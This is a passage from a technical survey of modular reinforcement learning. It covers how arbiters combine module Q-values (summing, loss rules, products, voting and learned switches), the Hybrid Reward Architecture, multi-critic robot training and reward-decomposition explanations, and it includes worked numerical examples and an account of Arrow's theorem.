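This is the ordinary Sarsa update for a single learner whose reward is Σ_i r_i and whose Q-value is Σ_i Q_i. If the modules use lookup tables over the full state, with the same α and γ, the modular agent behaves exactly like that single learner at every step. Any theorem about the single learner then applies to the sum.

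Singh and colleagues proved in 2000 that Sarsa with a lookup table converges on the best policy under certain conditions. The agent must keep trying every action in every state while the chance of a random move falls toward zero. One way to do this is to make that chance inversely proportional to the number of visits to the state. The learning rate must also fall at a suitable pace. If the agent instead keeps making a tenth of its moves at random, the modules learn values for a policy that includes those moves, as the Sarsa agent beside the cliff did.

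The condition on what each module observes is harder to meet. A module's future reward depends on what the whole agent will do, which depends on what the other modules sense. Suppose a step towards food is worth 9 to the food module under a clear sky, but nothing when a hawk is circling, because the robot will turn back before reaching the food. If the food module cannot sense hawks and one appears a fifth of the time, the module learns the average, 7.2, with Sarsa. That value is too low under a clear sky and too high when a hawk is there, and the overestimate could be enough to send the robot out.

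The simplest way to meet the condition is to let every module observe the full state, but this removes the main reason for dividing the agent. Humphrys had already pointed out that summing over such modules amounts to a single learner with the full state. The modular version also needs more memory, because it stores one full table per module. Russell and Zimdars said that in some cases the modules' Q-values fit into much smaller state and action spaces. A module can safely ignore a feature that affects neither its own rewards nor any action of the agent that leads to them. Many features of the house robot's world would not meet this requirement. For example, the fire module could not safely ignore dirt, because dirt influences where the robot goes even though it does not affect the module's reward.

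The algebra therefore shows that the sum is exactly right when the modules have full information, although splitting the problem then saves no work. Using modules with partial information saves a great deal of work but makes the sum only approximate, and experiments are needed to measure how good the approximation is.

Russell and Zimdars also argued that modules should send Q-values rather than recommend actions. On the three-module table, the recommendations are X, Y and Y, so an arbiter that receives only these can never choose Z. Suppose Z, the hedge, were safer, and Safety and Nest both valued it at 7. Z would then total 19 and Y still 17, so the summing arbiter would choose Z, although no module ranks it first.

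They illustrated their results in two domains that required several behaviours to work together, and the Sarsa version did better than Q-learning in both. The difference matters particularly when modules share a resource. If each module learns a selfish policy for using it, adding up their values can lead to a tragedy of the commons, in which the agent uses up what all the modules depend on. The arbiter adds the values correctly, but they are based on futures that cannot all happen.

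### GM-Sarsa(0)

Sprague and Ballard published an almost identical method in the same year. The GM in GM-Sarsa(0) stands for greatest mass, and the (0) marks the basic one-step form of Sarsa. They described each goal as a separate decision problem with its own states and rewards, linked to the others only by the fact that the agent takes one action for all of them. Earlier methods solved each problem on its own and merged the solutions afterwards. Sprague and Ballard objected that policies optimised separately may work badly once merged, so their modules learn together, in the agent that will use them. Each time step goes as follows:

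1. Each module i reads its own part of the state, s_i, and looks up its Q-values.
2. The arbiter adds them up and executes the action a with the largest total, or occasionally a random one.
3. Each module receives its own reward r_i and reads its new state s′_i.
4. The arbiter chooses the next action a′ in the same way, and every module moves Q_i(s_i, a) towards r_i + γ Q_i(s′_i, a′).

*Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) treats GM-Sarsa and Q-decomposition as equivalent. But Russell and Zimdars promised a globally optimal policy for Q-decomposition, while Sprague and Ballard claimed only approximate solutions for GM-Sarsa. The claims probably differ because the guarantee covers modules that observe everything relevant to their future rewards, and each GM-Sarsa module observes only its own part of the problem.

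Sprague and Ballard's test, which Simpkins and Isbell adapted, shows how much splitting a task into modules shrinks the learning problem. In the adapted version, a rabbit moves in four directions on a 5 by 5 grid with one piece of food and a wolf. When the rabbit eats the food, a new piece appears elsewhere, and when the wolf catches the rabbit, the rabbit starts again in a new place, so the task never ends. The rabbit, food and wolf can each be in 25 places, so a single learner faces 25³ = 15,625 states and 62,500 Q-values. A food module needs only the positions of the rabbit and the food, and a wolf module needs only those of the rabbit and the wolf, so each has 625 states. Together they store 5,000 Q-values.

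Simpkins and Isbell used the original settings, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a probability of random moves that fell steadily from 0.4. They paused learning at a hundred points during training and measured the average score per step over 1,000 test runs without random moves. According to them, GM-Sarsa had already beaten undivided Q-learning and Sarsa agents on this problem, and both 2003 papers found that Sarsa modules did better than Q-learning modules under a summing arbiter.

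The rewards in their version fit the summed-value rule unusually well. The food module gets 1.0 for eating and −0.1 on every other step. The wolf module gets −1.0 for being caught and 0.1 on every other step. The summed reward is therefore 1.1 for a meal, 0 for an ordinary step and −1.1 for a capture. The researchers scored the rabbit separately, with 1 for a meal, 0.5 for an ordinary step and 0 for a capture. This score is the summed reward divided by 2.2, plus 0.5. In a world that never ends, neither change affects which policy is best, so an agent that maximises the sum also maximises the score. Only the modules' partial view can cause the agent to choose a worse policy. That makes the task a fair test of the approximation, but a poor guide to problems in which nobody knows how the modules' rewards relate to the overall goal.

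Sprague and Ballard later used GM-Sarsa to schedule eye movements. Other researchers have used it, or methods derived from it, to control robots, plan maintenance in the petroleum industry and steer the plot of interactive stories. Simpkins and Isbell note that in each case a single team wrote all the modules and could give them comparable rewards.

Some later work keeps the sum but drops the conditions that justify it. Zhang, Song and Ballard (2015), in *Global Policy Construction in Modular Reinforcement Learning*, compared three arbiters in a 9 by 9 grid where an agent collected prizes while avoiding obstacles and a predator. Every object had its own module. The first arbiter added up the Q-values. The second took the favourite action of the module whose Q-values had the highest standard deviation across actions. The third let each module vote for its favourite action, with that standard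 deviation as its number of votes. On the three-module table, Food has a standard deviation of 3.7 and the other two modules have 2.4 each, so the second arbiter chooses X, while the third chooses Y by 4.9 votes to 3.7.

Each type of module was trained beforehand on its own task. Sarsa then has no advantage over Q-learning, because its update uses the module's own next action and not the whole agent's. The discount factors also differed, at 0.7 for prizes, 0.1 for the predator and 0 for obstacles. The penalty for being caught was 100, but with a discount factor of 0.1 it counts for only 10 if the capture is one step later and 1 if it is two steps later. The predator module therefore has little influence until the predator is close. This may well be sensible, but because the discount factors differ, the sum of the modules' values is no longer the value of any overall reward.

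The team tested 21 obstacle densities, with 1,000 random maps for each. All three arbiters collected the prizes more often and in fewer steps than an agent that moved at random or one that looked a single step ahead. These are weak baselines, so the experiment shows only that separately trained modules can work together in a simple world. It does not test whether they lose much by ignoring one another during training. Zhang and his colleagues noted that their modules were fairly independent and that the problem could be harder when modules are not.

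### The outvoted module

Humphrys expected summing to do badly in an agent with many modules, because it would choose safe options and no single module could persuade it to take a risk. He gave this example with seven modules:

| Module | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B to G, each | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 28 | 30 |

The summed-value rule takes action 2, which lowers module A's value by 10 and raises the values of six other modules by 2 each. The loss rules would take action 1, because A loses more under action 2 than any other module loses under action 1.

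He argued that A must be in a state from which it cannot recover. If the agent could take action 2, return and then take action 1, A's expected reward after the two-step delay would be 3.6 rather than 0, with γ at 0.6. He therefore thought that the rule may give up future reward for a small gain now, even when the overall reward is roughly the sum of the modules' rewards, because A can contribute nothing once the agent has missed the chance to collect A's reward.

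The last step counts the same loss twice. An accurate Q-value already includes everything the module will receive from then on, so the 10 in the table is A's entire loss from being overruled. The six gains of 2 add up to 12, which is more than that loss. If the designer wants to maximize the sum, action 2 is correct, and choosing A's preferred action would lose the agent 2 points.

The example is more troubling when the Q-values are inaccurate. Suppose A is a battery module and action 2 leaves the robot stranded with a flat battery. That would ruin the other six modules' goals too, so their true values for action 2 would be close to 0. But a dirt module that cannot sense the battery may still value the nearest dirt at 5. The majority for action 2 would then consist of six modules that cannot detect the danger.

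A designer may also want something other than the sum. Humphrys equated summing values with Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, the greatest happiness for the greatest number, and noted that the sum doesn't depend on how value is divided among the modules. One module with a value of 100 and nine with 0 give the same sum as ten modules with 10 each. Choosing the most equal outcome doesn't solve this, because all the modules could be equally badly off.

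The obvious remedy is to raise A's rewards, and any increase of more than a fifth makes action 1 win. Humphrys objected that this would also strengthen A in every other state. That is a problem only for a designer who wants A to prevail in emergencies and give way the rest of the time. Someone who accepts the sum would hold that a goal that deserves more weight deserves it everywhere.

The number of modules also affects the choice. Safety and Nest have identical values in the three-module table. If the designer had built only one of them, the totals would be 12 for X, 9 for Y and 10 for Z, and the robot would cross the open ground. Splitting one goal between two modules does no harm if they also split its reward, but if each receives the full reward, the goal counts twice.

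Humphrys also gave a case that favours summing:

| Module | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.98 |

Action 4 nearly satisfies three of the four modules, and the summed-value rule selects it. The pure worst-loss rule ranks the four actions equally, because each one makes some module lose 1. He thought such states would be rare, for the same reason he gave in defence of the loss rules, but he did not check.

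Another method, which he adapted from a 1992 system by John Grefenstette, multiplies the Q-values. On the three-module table the products are 40 for X, 64 for Y and 125 for Z, so the robot forages along the hedge. A value near zero makes the whole product small, so each module can nearly veto an action. The rule needs every value to be positive, and it can overrule a minority with strong preferences even where the sum would not. If one action is worth 2.5 to one module and 0.1 to each of three others, and a second is worth 0.1 to the first module and 0.3 to each of the rest, the sum favours the first action by 2.8 to 1.0, but the product favours the second by 0.0027 to 0.0025.

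A user can also remove terms from the sum. *Strategy Masking* (2025), which cites Karlsson's work and Russell and Zimdars's as forerunners, trains an agent whose value estimate has separate components for particular kinds of behaviour. The user then hides some of these components when the agent makes decisions, to steer it away from behaviour it has learned to find rewarding. In the three-module table, hiding Nest makes the robot choose the feeding patch instead of the burrow. However, the remaining values were learned while the hidden component still influenced the agent's actions. Food's 10 for X, for example, is the food reward expected when the robot also tends its nest, so the sum is not the exact value of the new policy until the modules have learned again.

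## One network with a separate value estimate for each reward

A deep neural network can estimate Q-values without a separate table entry for every state, even when its input is the screen of a video game. This weakens one of the original reasons for building an agent from modules, but researchers have kept splitting the value estimates, usually across several heads of one network. In most of this work the agent has one task and one overall score, and the split is meant to make that score easier to predict or to let designers see why the agent acts as it does.

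### Why split a single task

Suppose an agent collects fruit on a 10 by 10 grid. Fruit can appear in ten places, and five of them hold fruit at the start. The total future reward depends on the agent's position and which fruits are left, so there are about 64,000 cases to learn (100 positions times 637 possible sets of remaining fruit). The future reward from one fruit, while it is there, depends only on the agent's position, so a head for that fruit has 100 cases to learn.

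In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) justified splitting a single task by arguing that a network generalises well when a few features determine the value, and badly when the value depends on everything at once. They also noted that two very different value functions can lead to the same choices, even though one is much easier to learn. They looked for an easily learned function that still leads to good choices, and gave up the best possible policy, which Russell and Zimdars had wanted from their modules, to learn faster.

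The idea grew out of an earlier framework from the same laboratory, Maluuba in Montreal. *Improving Scalability of Reinforcement Learning by Separation of Concerns* (van Seijen, Fatemi and Romoff, 2016) divides one task among several agents that send each other signals. Each agent has its own reward and earns part of it by acting on the others' signals. In a maze test, a high-level agent chose a compass direction and a low-level agent chose the movements. The low-level agent earned 1 for a step in the requested direction and lost 5 for hitting a wall. Adding up to 20 useless actions slowed a single learner considerably but had little effect on the pair.

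The second test was Catch, a game in which a paddle has to catch a falling ball. The high-level agent saw the whole screen but acted only every second step, while the low-level agent acted at every step but saw only the area around the paddle. The pair learned significantly faster than a single learner. Their final performance depended on how much the low-level agent was rewarded for taking the action the high-level agent suggested. With no such reward, the low-level agent had no incentive to follow the suggestions, and with a very large one it always followed them. An intermediate reward worked best. The designer therefore uses this reward to set how much influence each agent has, and needs no separate arbiter.

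Q-learning is guaranteed to converge in this framework only if the agents do not depend on one another in a circular way. When they do, the researchers remove the circularity by having an agent learn as if the others followed a fixed policy, which can be as simple as moving at random. The Hybrid Reward Architecture uses a similar method.

### The Hybrid Reward Architecture

The designer writes the environment's reward as a sum of n parts, R = R_1 + … + R_n, so that each part depends on few features. The network has shared lower layers and one head for each part. Head k outputs a value Q_k(s, a) for every action, and a last layer with fixed weights of 1 adds the heads' values for each action. The agent takes the action with the largest total, which is the summed-value rule.

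The difference from an ordinary deep Q-network (DQN) is in the training. A DQN compares its one estimate with one target. The Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) compares each head with a target of its own and adds up the squared errors:

loss = Σ_k [ R_k + γ max_b Q_k(s′, b) − Q_k(s, a) ]²

The values inside the target come from a slightly older copy of the network, which keeps the target from moving at every step. Suppose one head's estimate is 2 too high and another's is 2 too low. Their total is right, so the error on the total is 0 and the network learns nothing from it. The separate squared errors add up to 4 + 4 = 8, so training on them corrects both heads.

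Because of the maximum in this formula, each head estimates the value of its own best policy, which is generally not what the agent will do, so the total can be too high. The team also tried a target without that problem, in which every head evaluates an agent that moves at random:

R_k + γ × (the average of Q_k(s′, b) over all actions b)

All the heads then evaluate the same policy, so their sum is exactly the value of that policy under the overall reward, by the same algebra that justified Sarsa modules. That policy moves at random, whereas the agent chooses the action after which moving at random would yield the most reward. This can still work well in tasks about getting to places, because a random walker is more likely to reach a fruit when it starts nearby, so the values rise towards the fruit. The same target would probably make an agent too timid beside a cliff, where a random walker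 often falls.

### Fruit and Ms. Pac-Man

In the team's first experiment, the fruit task, each fruit gave a reward of 1, and an episode ended when the agent had eaten all five or after 300 steps. HRA and the DQN used the same network, with 110 inputs, a hidden layer of 250 units and ten heads with four outputs each. Both learned from the moves of a random agent, and the team tuned the learning rate and discount factor separately for each method.

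HRA clearly outperformed the DQN. It did best with the random-policy target, while the DQN did best with the usual one. The researchers then added knowledge by hand, in stages. They first gave each head only the agent's position and the presence of its own fruit. This improved HRA, but the same pruned network made the DQN worse, so pruning alone did not help. Next they gave each head its terminal states, from which it could get no more reward. The input was now so simple that they removed the hidden layer, which turned the heads into lookup tables, and performance improved sharply. Finally they trained each head to reach its location whether or not a fruit was there, so it could learn even when its fruit was missing.

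The better-known result, on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, also relied on tables. The player eats pellets in a maze, avoids four ghosts and can briefly eat them after swallowing a power pellet. Van Seijen's team extracted the position of every object from the screen, gave each pellet, fruit and ghost its own head, and added a penalty of 1,000 points for touching a ghost. The heads used close to 1,800 value functions, each estimating how soon a randomly moving player would reach one spot in one of the mazes. Each function had only about a thousand states, so the team did not need a deep network. An object's head took the values for the object's current spot and multiplied them by what the object was worth.

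The main baseline was A3C, a deep reinforcement learning method that trains a policy and a value estimate together. One version of A3C learned from pixels and the other from the extracted object positions. Scores depend on the starting point because the game is deterministic, so an agent that always starts in the same place can memorize one route. The random starting points came from a human's game.

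| Player | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| A3C, pixels | 2,168 | 626 |
| A3C, object positions | 2,423 | 589 |
| Best earlier result | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |

HRA reached these scores after about 150 million frames, against 800 million for A3C, and its score dropped little when the start varied. Giving A3C the extracted objects barely helped it, so the difficulty of the game did not come from recognising things on the screen. However, HRA also had the split reward and a built-in rule that an object's value is its worth times its reachability, and A3C had neither. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from splitting the reward. The HRA score also comes from the best of several settings, in which the researchers normalised the heads for scoring points because the ghost heads otherwise outweighed them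 when few pellets were left.

They also reported the maximum possible score, 999,990, compared with a human record of 266,330. To reach it, they added a head that stored every sequence of moves that had cleared a level without losing a life. When the agent played that level again, the head gave each stored move a value high enough that the agent always chose it. This method relies on the game's determinism and does not generalise, as the team acknowledged, so the score is not evidence for splitting rewards.

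### Separate estimates for exploration

An agent that only takes the action with the highest value tends to repeat itself, so designers often add a bonus for trying new things. HRA handles this with additional heads. One outputs random values between 0 and 20 for the first 50 steps, so that the games start differently. Another favours actions that the agent has rarely taken in a state:

bonus(s, a) = κ √( N^(1/4) / n(s, a) )

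N is the number of actions the agent has taken so far, n(s, a) is how often it has taken action a in state s, and κ sets the size of the bonus. Every version of HRA with at least one of these heads passed 10,000 points in training, and the version with neither did very poorly.

A single estimate of the game's own reward plus such a bonus has to track a changing target, because the bonus shrinks as the agent becomes familiar with a place, while a pellet stays worth 10 points. It also requires the same discount factor for both. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues used separate estimates in random network distillation, a method that pays a bonus for unfamiliar screens. One head estimated the game reward up to the end of the game, with a discount factor of 0.999. A second estimated the bonus with a factor of 0.99 and continued into the next game, since dying doesn't make unexplored rooms any more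 familiar. The agent learned one policy from the two estimates combined.

### Several critics, one policy

Burda's agent belongs to a wider group of methods that are now common in robotics. Robots usually have continuous actions, such as a target angle for each joint, and cannot look up the best one in a list. Their designers train a policy network, the actor, which outputs the action, and a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward the policy will collect from each state. If an action turns out better than the critic estimated, the update makes it more likely. The size of this surprise is the advantage, which in its simplest form is:

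A = r + γ V(s′) − V(s)

A critic's value V(s) estimates the expected return from state s. A multi-critic method splits the reward into groups and gives each group a critic with its own value V_i and advantage A_i. The actor learns from a weighted sum of these advantages. For example, if the weights are equal and an action has an advantage of 1 for walking and -0.5 for foot placement, the sum is positive and the action becomes slightly more likely.

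If the estimates were perfect, this sum would equal the advantage that a single critic computes from the weighted total reward. Any benefit must therefore come from better estimates, or from rescaling the advantages before the actor uses them. Better estimates are most likely to matter for rare rewards, because a bonus that the robot earns once every few seconds can easily be hard to detect amid variation in rewards that arrive fifty times a second.

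The clearest test comes from a four-legged robot that does parkour. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *PUMA*, trained it to kick off slanted walls so as to cross wide gaps and get onto high platforms. One critic estimated the reward for keeping to the commanded speed, a second the reward for putting the front feet near suggested footholds, and a third the penalties for jerky or wasteful movement. The team then retrained the robot with a single critic for everything. They ran 1,000 simulated trials, and 10 trials with the real robot on each terrain:

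| Terrain | Three critics, simulated | One critic, simulated | Three critics, real | One critic, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping stones | 98.7% | 96.8% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Gap, 60° wall | 98.6% | 90.9% | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Gap, 80° wall | 96.2% | 45.7% | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Platform, 60° wall | 96.8% | 89.0% | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Platform, 80° wall | 94.7% | 19.9% | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

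In simulation, the extra critics made little difference on stepping stones but a very large difference on steep walls. There, the single-critic robot turned its body towards the wall but pushed off too weakly, and in training it largely failed to collect the foothold reward. PUMA is a fairly clean test of splitting the critic because the team rescaled the advantages only after adding them, which kept the relative weights of the reward groups fixed. But three critic networks are also larger in total than one, and the experiment does not separate the effects of splitting and size. A thousand trials measure how reliable one trained policy is, but not how much the result would change if the team trained it again.

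Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TactileStep*, made a similar comparison with a two-legged Unitree G1 robot that has pressure sensors in its soles. One critic handled the rewards that give a steady signal, such as the reward for walking at the right speed, and the other handled those that matter only at certain moments, such as the penalty for a hard landing. With two critics, the peak landing force going down stairs was 321 newtons, compared with 580 with one critic, using the same rewards and training budget. On flat ground the figures were 278 and 307, and for a drop from a platform they were 311 and 334. The robot landed more softly with two critics on all six terrains, though the gain was usually much smaller than it was going down stairs.

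Other teams adopted several critics mainly to avoid the work of balancing rewards. In *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking*, Vijayan, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) trained a walking robot with an arm. Its two tasks conflict because walking favours a level body, while reaching far often requires a tilted one. They used separate critics for walking, arm control and footstep timing. The robot had trained only on a slow walk, but in simulation it could also trot when they changed the commanded foot movements. They credited the separate footstep critic, but they demonstrated the trot only with the multi-critic policy, so we can't tell whether a single-critic policy could have done the same.

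*APEX* (2025) describes legged robots with one critic for imitating an expert's movements and another for the task itself. In *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025), a four-legged robot learned to ride a skateboard, with separate critics for pushing, gliding and the transfer from simulation to the real world. Robots learning this task tend to avoid the board because riding it wastes energy. Both papers claim that separate critics make the result less sensitive to the exact reward weights. This is plausible, since both methods rescale each critic's estimates before adding them together.

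### Reading why the agent chose an action

Total Q-values show which action an agent prefers but not why. For example, the foraging robot might value going home (Y) at 17 and crossing the open ground (X) at 14. If the network has a separate head for each part of the reward, a designer can subtract X's value from Y's in each head. The differences are −9 for Food, +6 for Safety and +6 for Nest.

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, turned such differences into a short explanation. Their method first finds the smallest set of reasons in favour that outweighs all the reasons against. Here the reasons against going home total 9, so the set must include both Safety and Nest, since either alone gives only 6. The method then finds the smallest set of reasons against that makes every reason in the first set necessary, which here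 is just Food. With only three modules, the explanation includes all of them and so is no shorter than the full list. The method is more useful when an agent has a dozen rewards and only two or three determine the choice.

Their best example is Lunar Lander, a standard test in which an agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. The agent gains 100 points for a safe landing and loses 100 for a crash. It also receives shaping rewards along the way for being near the pad, slow and upright. In one state close to the pad, the agent preferred firing its main engine to doing nothing. The value estimates for low speed and closeness to the pad explained this preference, and the estimate for crashing hardly mattered. The researchers found the same at most other decision points. This need not be a fault, since the shaping rewards also encourage a safe landing, but a designer who thought the crash penalty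 was driving these choices would be wrong.

Such explanations are reliable only if each head estimates its reward under the policy the whole agent follows. Each of HRA's heads instead assumes its own best policy, so their explanations can mislead. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore used an update that finds the next action with the highest summed value across the heads, then updates every head using its own value for that action. They proved that with lookup tables each head converges to its correct share of the value of the best overall policy.

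### Diagnosing a badly trained agent

MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues at Sony AI (2022) used the same kind of split in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* to find out why training goes wrong. They started from soft actor-critic, a widely used method that also rewards the policy for staying somewhat random. Their version has one Q-value head for each part of the reward and one for the randomness bonus. All the heads evaluate the same policy, which the agent updates to increase their weighted sum.

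Soft actor-critic keeps two critic networks and uses the lower of their estimates to guard against overestimation. When each network estimates a separate value for each part of the reward, taking the lower estimate for each part performed significantly worse than the original algorithm with a single value estimate. Suppose the first network estimates 5 and 1 for two parts of the reward, and the second estimates 2 and 4. Both totals are 6, but taking the lower value for each part gives 2 + 1 = 3, which is far too low. The solution is to use all the estimates from whichever network has the lower total.

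The heads also interfered with each other in the shared layers, where an update that improves one head can make another worse. The team addressed this with CAGrad, which adjusts each update to favour the head that is improving least. With both changes, the divided agent did slightly better than the original on average over eight simulated control tasks, though its results varied more. It did significantly better on an obstacle course for a two-legged walker. On a task with a simulated four-legged robot, the version without CAGrad did worst of all the methods.

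They also measured how much each part of the reward influences a decision. The policy follows the slope of the total value, the direction in which a small change of action raises it most. The influence of part i is how far that slope shifts when the calculation omits part i:

I_i = λ ‖ ∇_a Q(s, a) − ∇_a Q_without i(s, a) ‖

Here λ is a step size, and the bars give the length of the difference. Because the total is a sum, every part except i cancels, leaving only the steepness of part i's weighted value around the chosen action. A part can therefore be large and have no influence if the agent receives it whatever action it takes.

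On the obstacle course, the penalty for falling had more influence than the reward for moving forward early in training, which can leave an agent standing still. When the researchers started the penalty at a hundredth of its normal weight and raised it gradually, the walker made more progress and learned faster. In Lunar Lander, the predictions for the landing reward went wrong at the very end of the episode, because the simulator waited many steps after touchdown before giving the reward and nothing in the agent's input changed during that time. Adding an input for the time since the craft stopped moving markedly improved the predictions. The hints for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout training, as Juozapaitis and colleagues had seen with a different learning method.

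A designer can change a reward's weight and immediately recalculate the total value, as in *Strategy Masking*, but the heads still estimate values under the old policy until the agent is retrained.

### Whether the heads compete

Each head in the Sony agent estimates the return from one part of the reward under the shared policy, and the designer has already fixed the weights that combine these estimates into a total. The heads don't propose actions. In W-learning, by contrast, each module proposes its own action, and its W-value depends on which other module is in control. It is therefore misleading to describe the heads of an agent with one shared policy and a fixed weighted sum as rival drives, or to say that the penalty for falling beat the reward for walking.

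A perfect single critic trained on the total reward would lead to the same decisions. A foraging robot with one head that outputs 14, 17 and 15 for the three actions goes home, just as the robot with three heads does. PUMA's critics have even less influence on the choice of action, because they use terrain information that only the simulator has, and the real robot runs without them. The jump from 19.9% to 94.7% on the steepest platform therefore comes entirely from what the actor learned in training, not from arbitration between the critics.

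HRA is closer to a strictly modular agent. When its heads use the maximum in their targets, each head has its own best course of action, and these can conflict. The heads are then modules, and the arbiter chooses actions by summing their values. In Ms. Pac-Man, the head that replays recorded moves has values large enough to determine the choice alone, which makes arbitration winner-take-all in practice. Robotics work such as that of Vijayan and colleagues rescales each group's advantages before adding them, so a group's effective weight changes during training with how much its advantages vary.

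Heads do conflict over the weights of the layers they share, because an update that improves one head's estimates can worsen another's. Each update has to resolve this conflict. CAGrad does so by favouring the head that is improving least, which resembles Humphrys's rule of minimising the worst unhappiness. But this conflict occurs during training and concerns the accuracy of the estimates, so it would arise even if every head gave the same action the highest value.

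## Training an arbiter on an overall reward

Every rule so far adds or compares numbers from different modules. The summed-value rule adds Food's 10 to Safety's 2, and the worst-loss rule compares Food's loss of 9 with Safety's loss of 6. This makes sense if one designer chose all the rewards on a single scale. If one programmer wrote Food and another wrote Safety, Food's 10 and Safety's 8 can't be compared directly, like prices in yen and pounds. An arbiter could instead ignore the sizes of the values and learn which module to follow, but then it needs its own reward to learn from.

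### Why no fixed rule meets every demand

In partial programming, a programmer writes part of an agent's behaviour and leaves the rest for the agent to learn. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, argued that no fixed rule can arbitrate ideally between modules with different goals. They compared such modules to voters and applied the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem about voting.

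Simpkins and Isbell list the conditions that an ideal arbiter should meet. In terms of modules, with an arbiter that ranks the actions and executes the top one, they are:

- Universality: the arbiter can handle any set of modules, whatever their Q-values.
- Unanimity: if every module values X above Y, the arbiter ranks X above Y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the arbiter's ranking of X and Y depends only on the modules' values for X and Y, not on their values for Z.
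- Scale invariance: rescaling one module's Q-values does not change the arbiter's choice.
- Non-dictatorship: no module gets its way all the time.

With three or more actions, no rule meets all five conditions. Simpkins and Isbell cite a 1980 proof without giving it, but the main step is short. By independence, the arbiter must rank X against Y using only each module's values for those two actions. Suppose Food's values are 10 and 1. By scale invariance, the ranking must stay the same if Food's author had used other units and made them 1,000 and 100. If the author may also add a constant, the values could be 1,000 and 999. Rescaling and adding a constant can turn any two unequal values into any other two in the same order. The arbiter can therefore use only the order of the two values, so each module has one vote on each pair of actions.

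Simpkins and Isbell mention only scaling, but adding a constant matters here too. Humphrys adapted a method from Grefenstette that multiplies the modules' Q-values together. If every value is positive, this method meets all the conditions under pure scaling, because tripling Food's values triples every product. Adding a constant to Food's values, however, can change which action the method chooses. Requiring invariance to constants as well is reasonable, since a fixed bonus on every step of a never-ending task doesn't change which actions are best for a module.

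Votes on pairs can go round in a circle. Suppose the hedge is a little safer than the burrow and the open ground has some nesting material:

| Module | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Safety | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Nest | 4 | 8 | 2 |

Food and Nest vote for X over Z, Food and Safety vote for Z over Y, and Safety and Nest vote for Y over X. Every action loses to another by two votes to one, so a majority vote produces no ranking. The summed-value rule avoids this because it uses the sizes of the gaps between values. It selects Y, which totals 17 against 16 for each of the others.

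Arrow showed that other ways of counting votes fail as well. A group of modules is decisive if the arbiter follows it on any pair of actions whenever its members agree. By unanimity, all the modules together are decisive. Any decisive group of two or more can be divided into two parts, A and B. Suppose A ranks the actions X, Y, Z, B ranks them Z, X, Y, and all the modules outside the group rank them Y, Z, X. A and B both rank X above Y, so the arbiter does too. If the arbiter also ranks X above Z, it follows A against every other module. If it doesn't, Z is at least level with X and therefore above Y, an order that only B shares. A further step, which again relies on independence, shows that a group is decisive if the arbiter follows it on one pair against all the other modules, so either A or B is decisive alone. Repeating the division leaves a single decisive module, whose preferences the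 arbiter always follows.

A designer has to give up one of the conditions. There is little reason to give up unanimity. Giving up universality works in special cases. For example, if the modules differ only in how they rank driving speeds, and each ranks speeds closer to its own ideal higher, majority votes never form a cycle. Giving up independence permits normalisation, which rescales every module's values to a common range, because the rescaling depends on all the available actions. The summed-value and highest-value rules give up scale invariance.

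Bhat and colleagues gave up non-dictatorship. They proposed a "benevolent dictator", a special module that decides which of the others to follow, but did not specify its algorithm. Giving up this condition matters less here than in voting, because the designer doesn't owe modules fairness. A robot that always obeys Safety is badly designed because it starves, whereas a separate module that makes every decision can avoid this by sometimes choosing Food.

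### Whether comparable rewards escape the theorem

A designer who prefers summing can reply that scale invariance is the wrong requirement. If the designer divides an overall reward among the modules, as in Russell and Zimdars's agents, all the Q-values are in the same unit. The summed-value rule meets the other four conditions. Scale invariance would even be a fault, because an agent should behave differently if fires become ten times as harmful.

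The reply works for that designer, but it does not help someone who has downloaded two modules from different authors, because the modules' own experience does not provide an exchange rate between them. The food module learns how many meals to expect from an action, but not how many meals an escape from a hawk is worth. A person has to provide that judgement, either as one multiplier for each module after the first or as an overall reward from which the agent can learn the trade-off.

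### A switch that learns which module to obey

Long-Ji Lin's hierarchical Q-learning, from 1993, takes the second course. The modules first learn their own tasks from their own rewards. The arbiter, which Humphrys called a switch, then learns by Q-learning, but its "actions" are the modules. Its Q-value Q_A(s, m) is the overall discounted reward it expects if it obeys module m in state s and chooses the best module at every step afterwards. After each step it makes this update, where r_A is the overall reward:

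Q_A(s, m) ← Q_A(s, m) + α [ r_A + γ max_k Q_A(s′, k) − Q_A(s, m) ]

The switch observes only the state and the overall reward, not the modules' Q-values. It learns from experience that following the Safety module leads to more reward when a hawk is near.

Simpkins and Isbell's Arbi-Q is close to Lin's method, although they designed it so that programmers could combine modules written separately. Each time step goes as follows:

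1. The arbiter observes the state s and chooses a module m, usually the one with the largest Q_A(s, m).
2. Module m reads the part of the state it needs and chooses an action a, usually its best one.
3. The agent executes a. The arbiter receives the overall reward r_A, and each module i receives its own reward r_i.
4. The arbiter updates Q_A(s, m) by Sarsa, using the module it chooses next in place of the maximum. Every module updates its own Q-value for a, whether or not the arbiter obeyed it.

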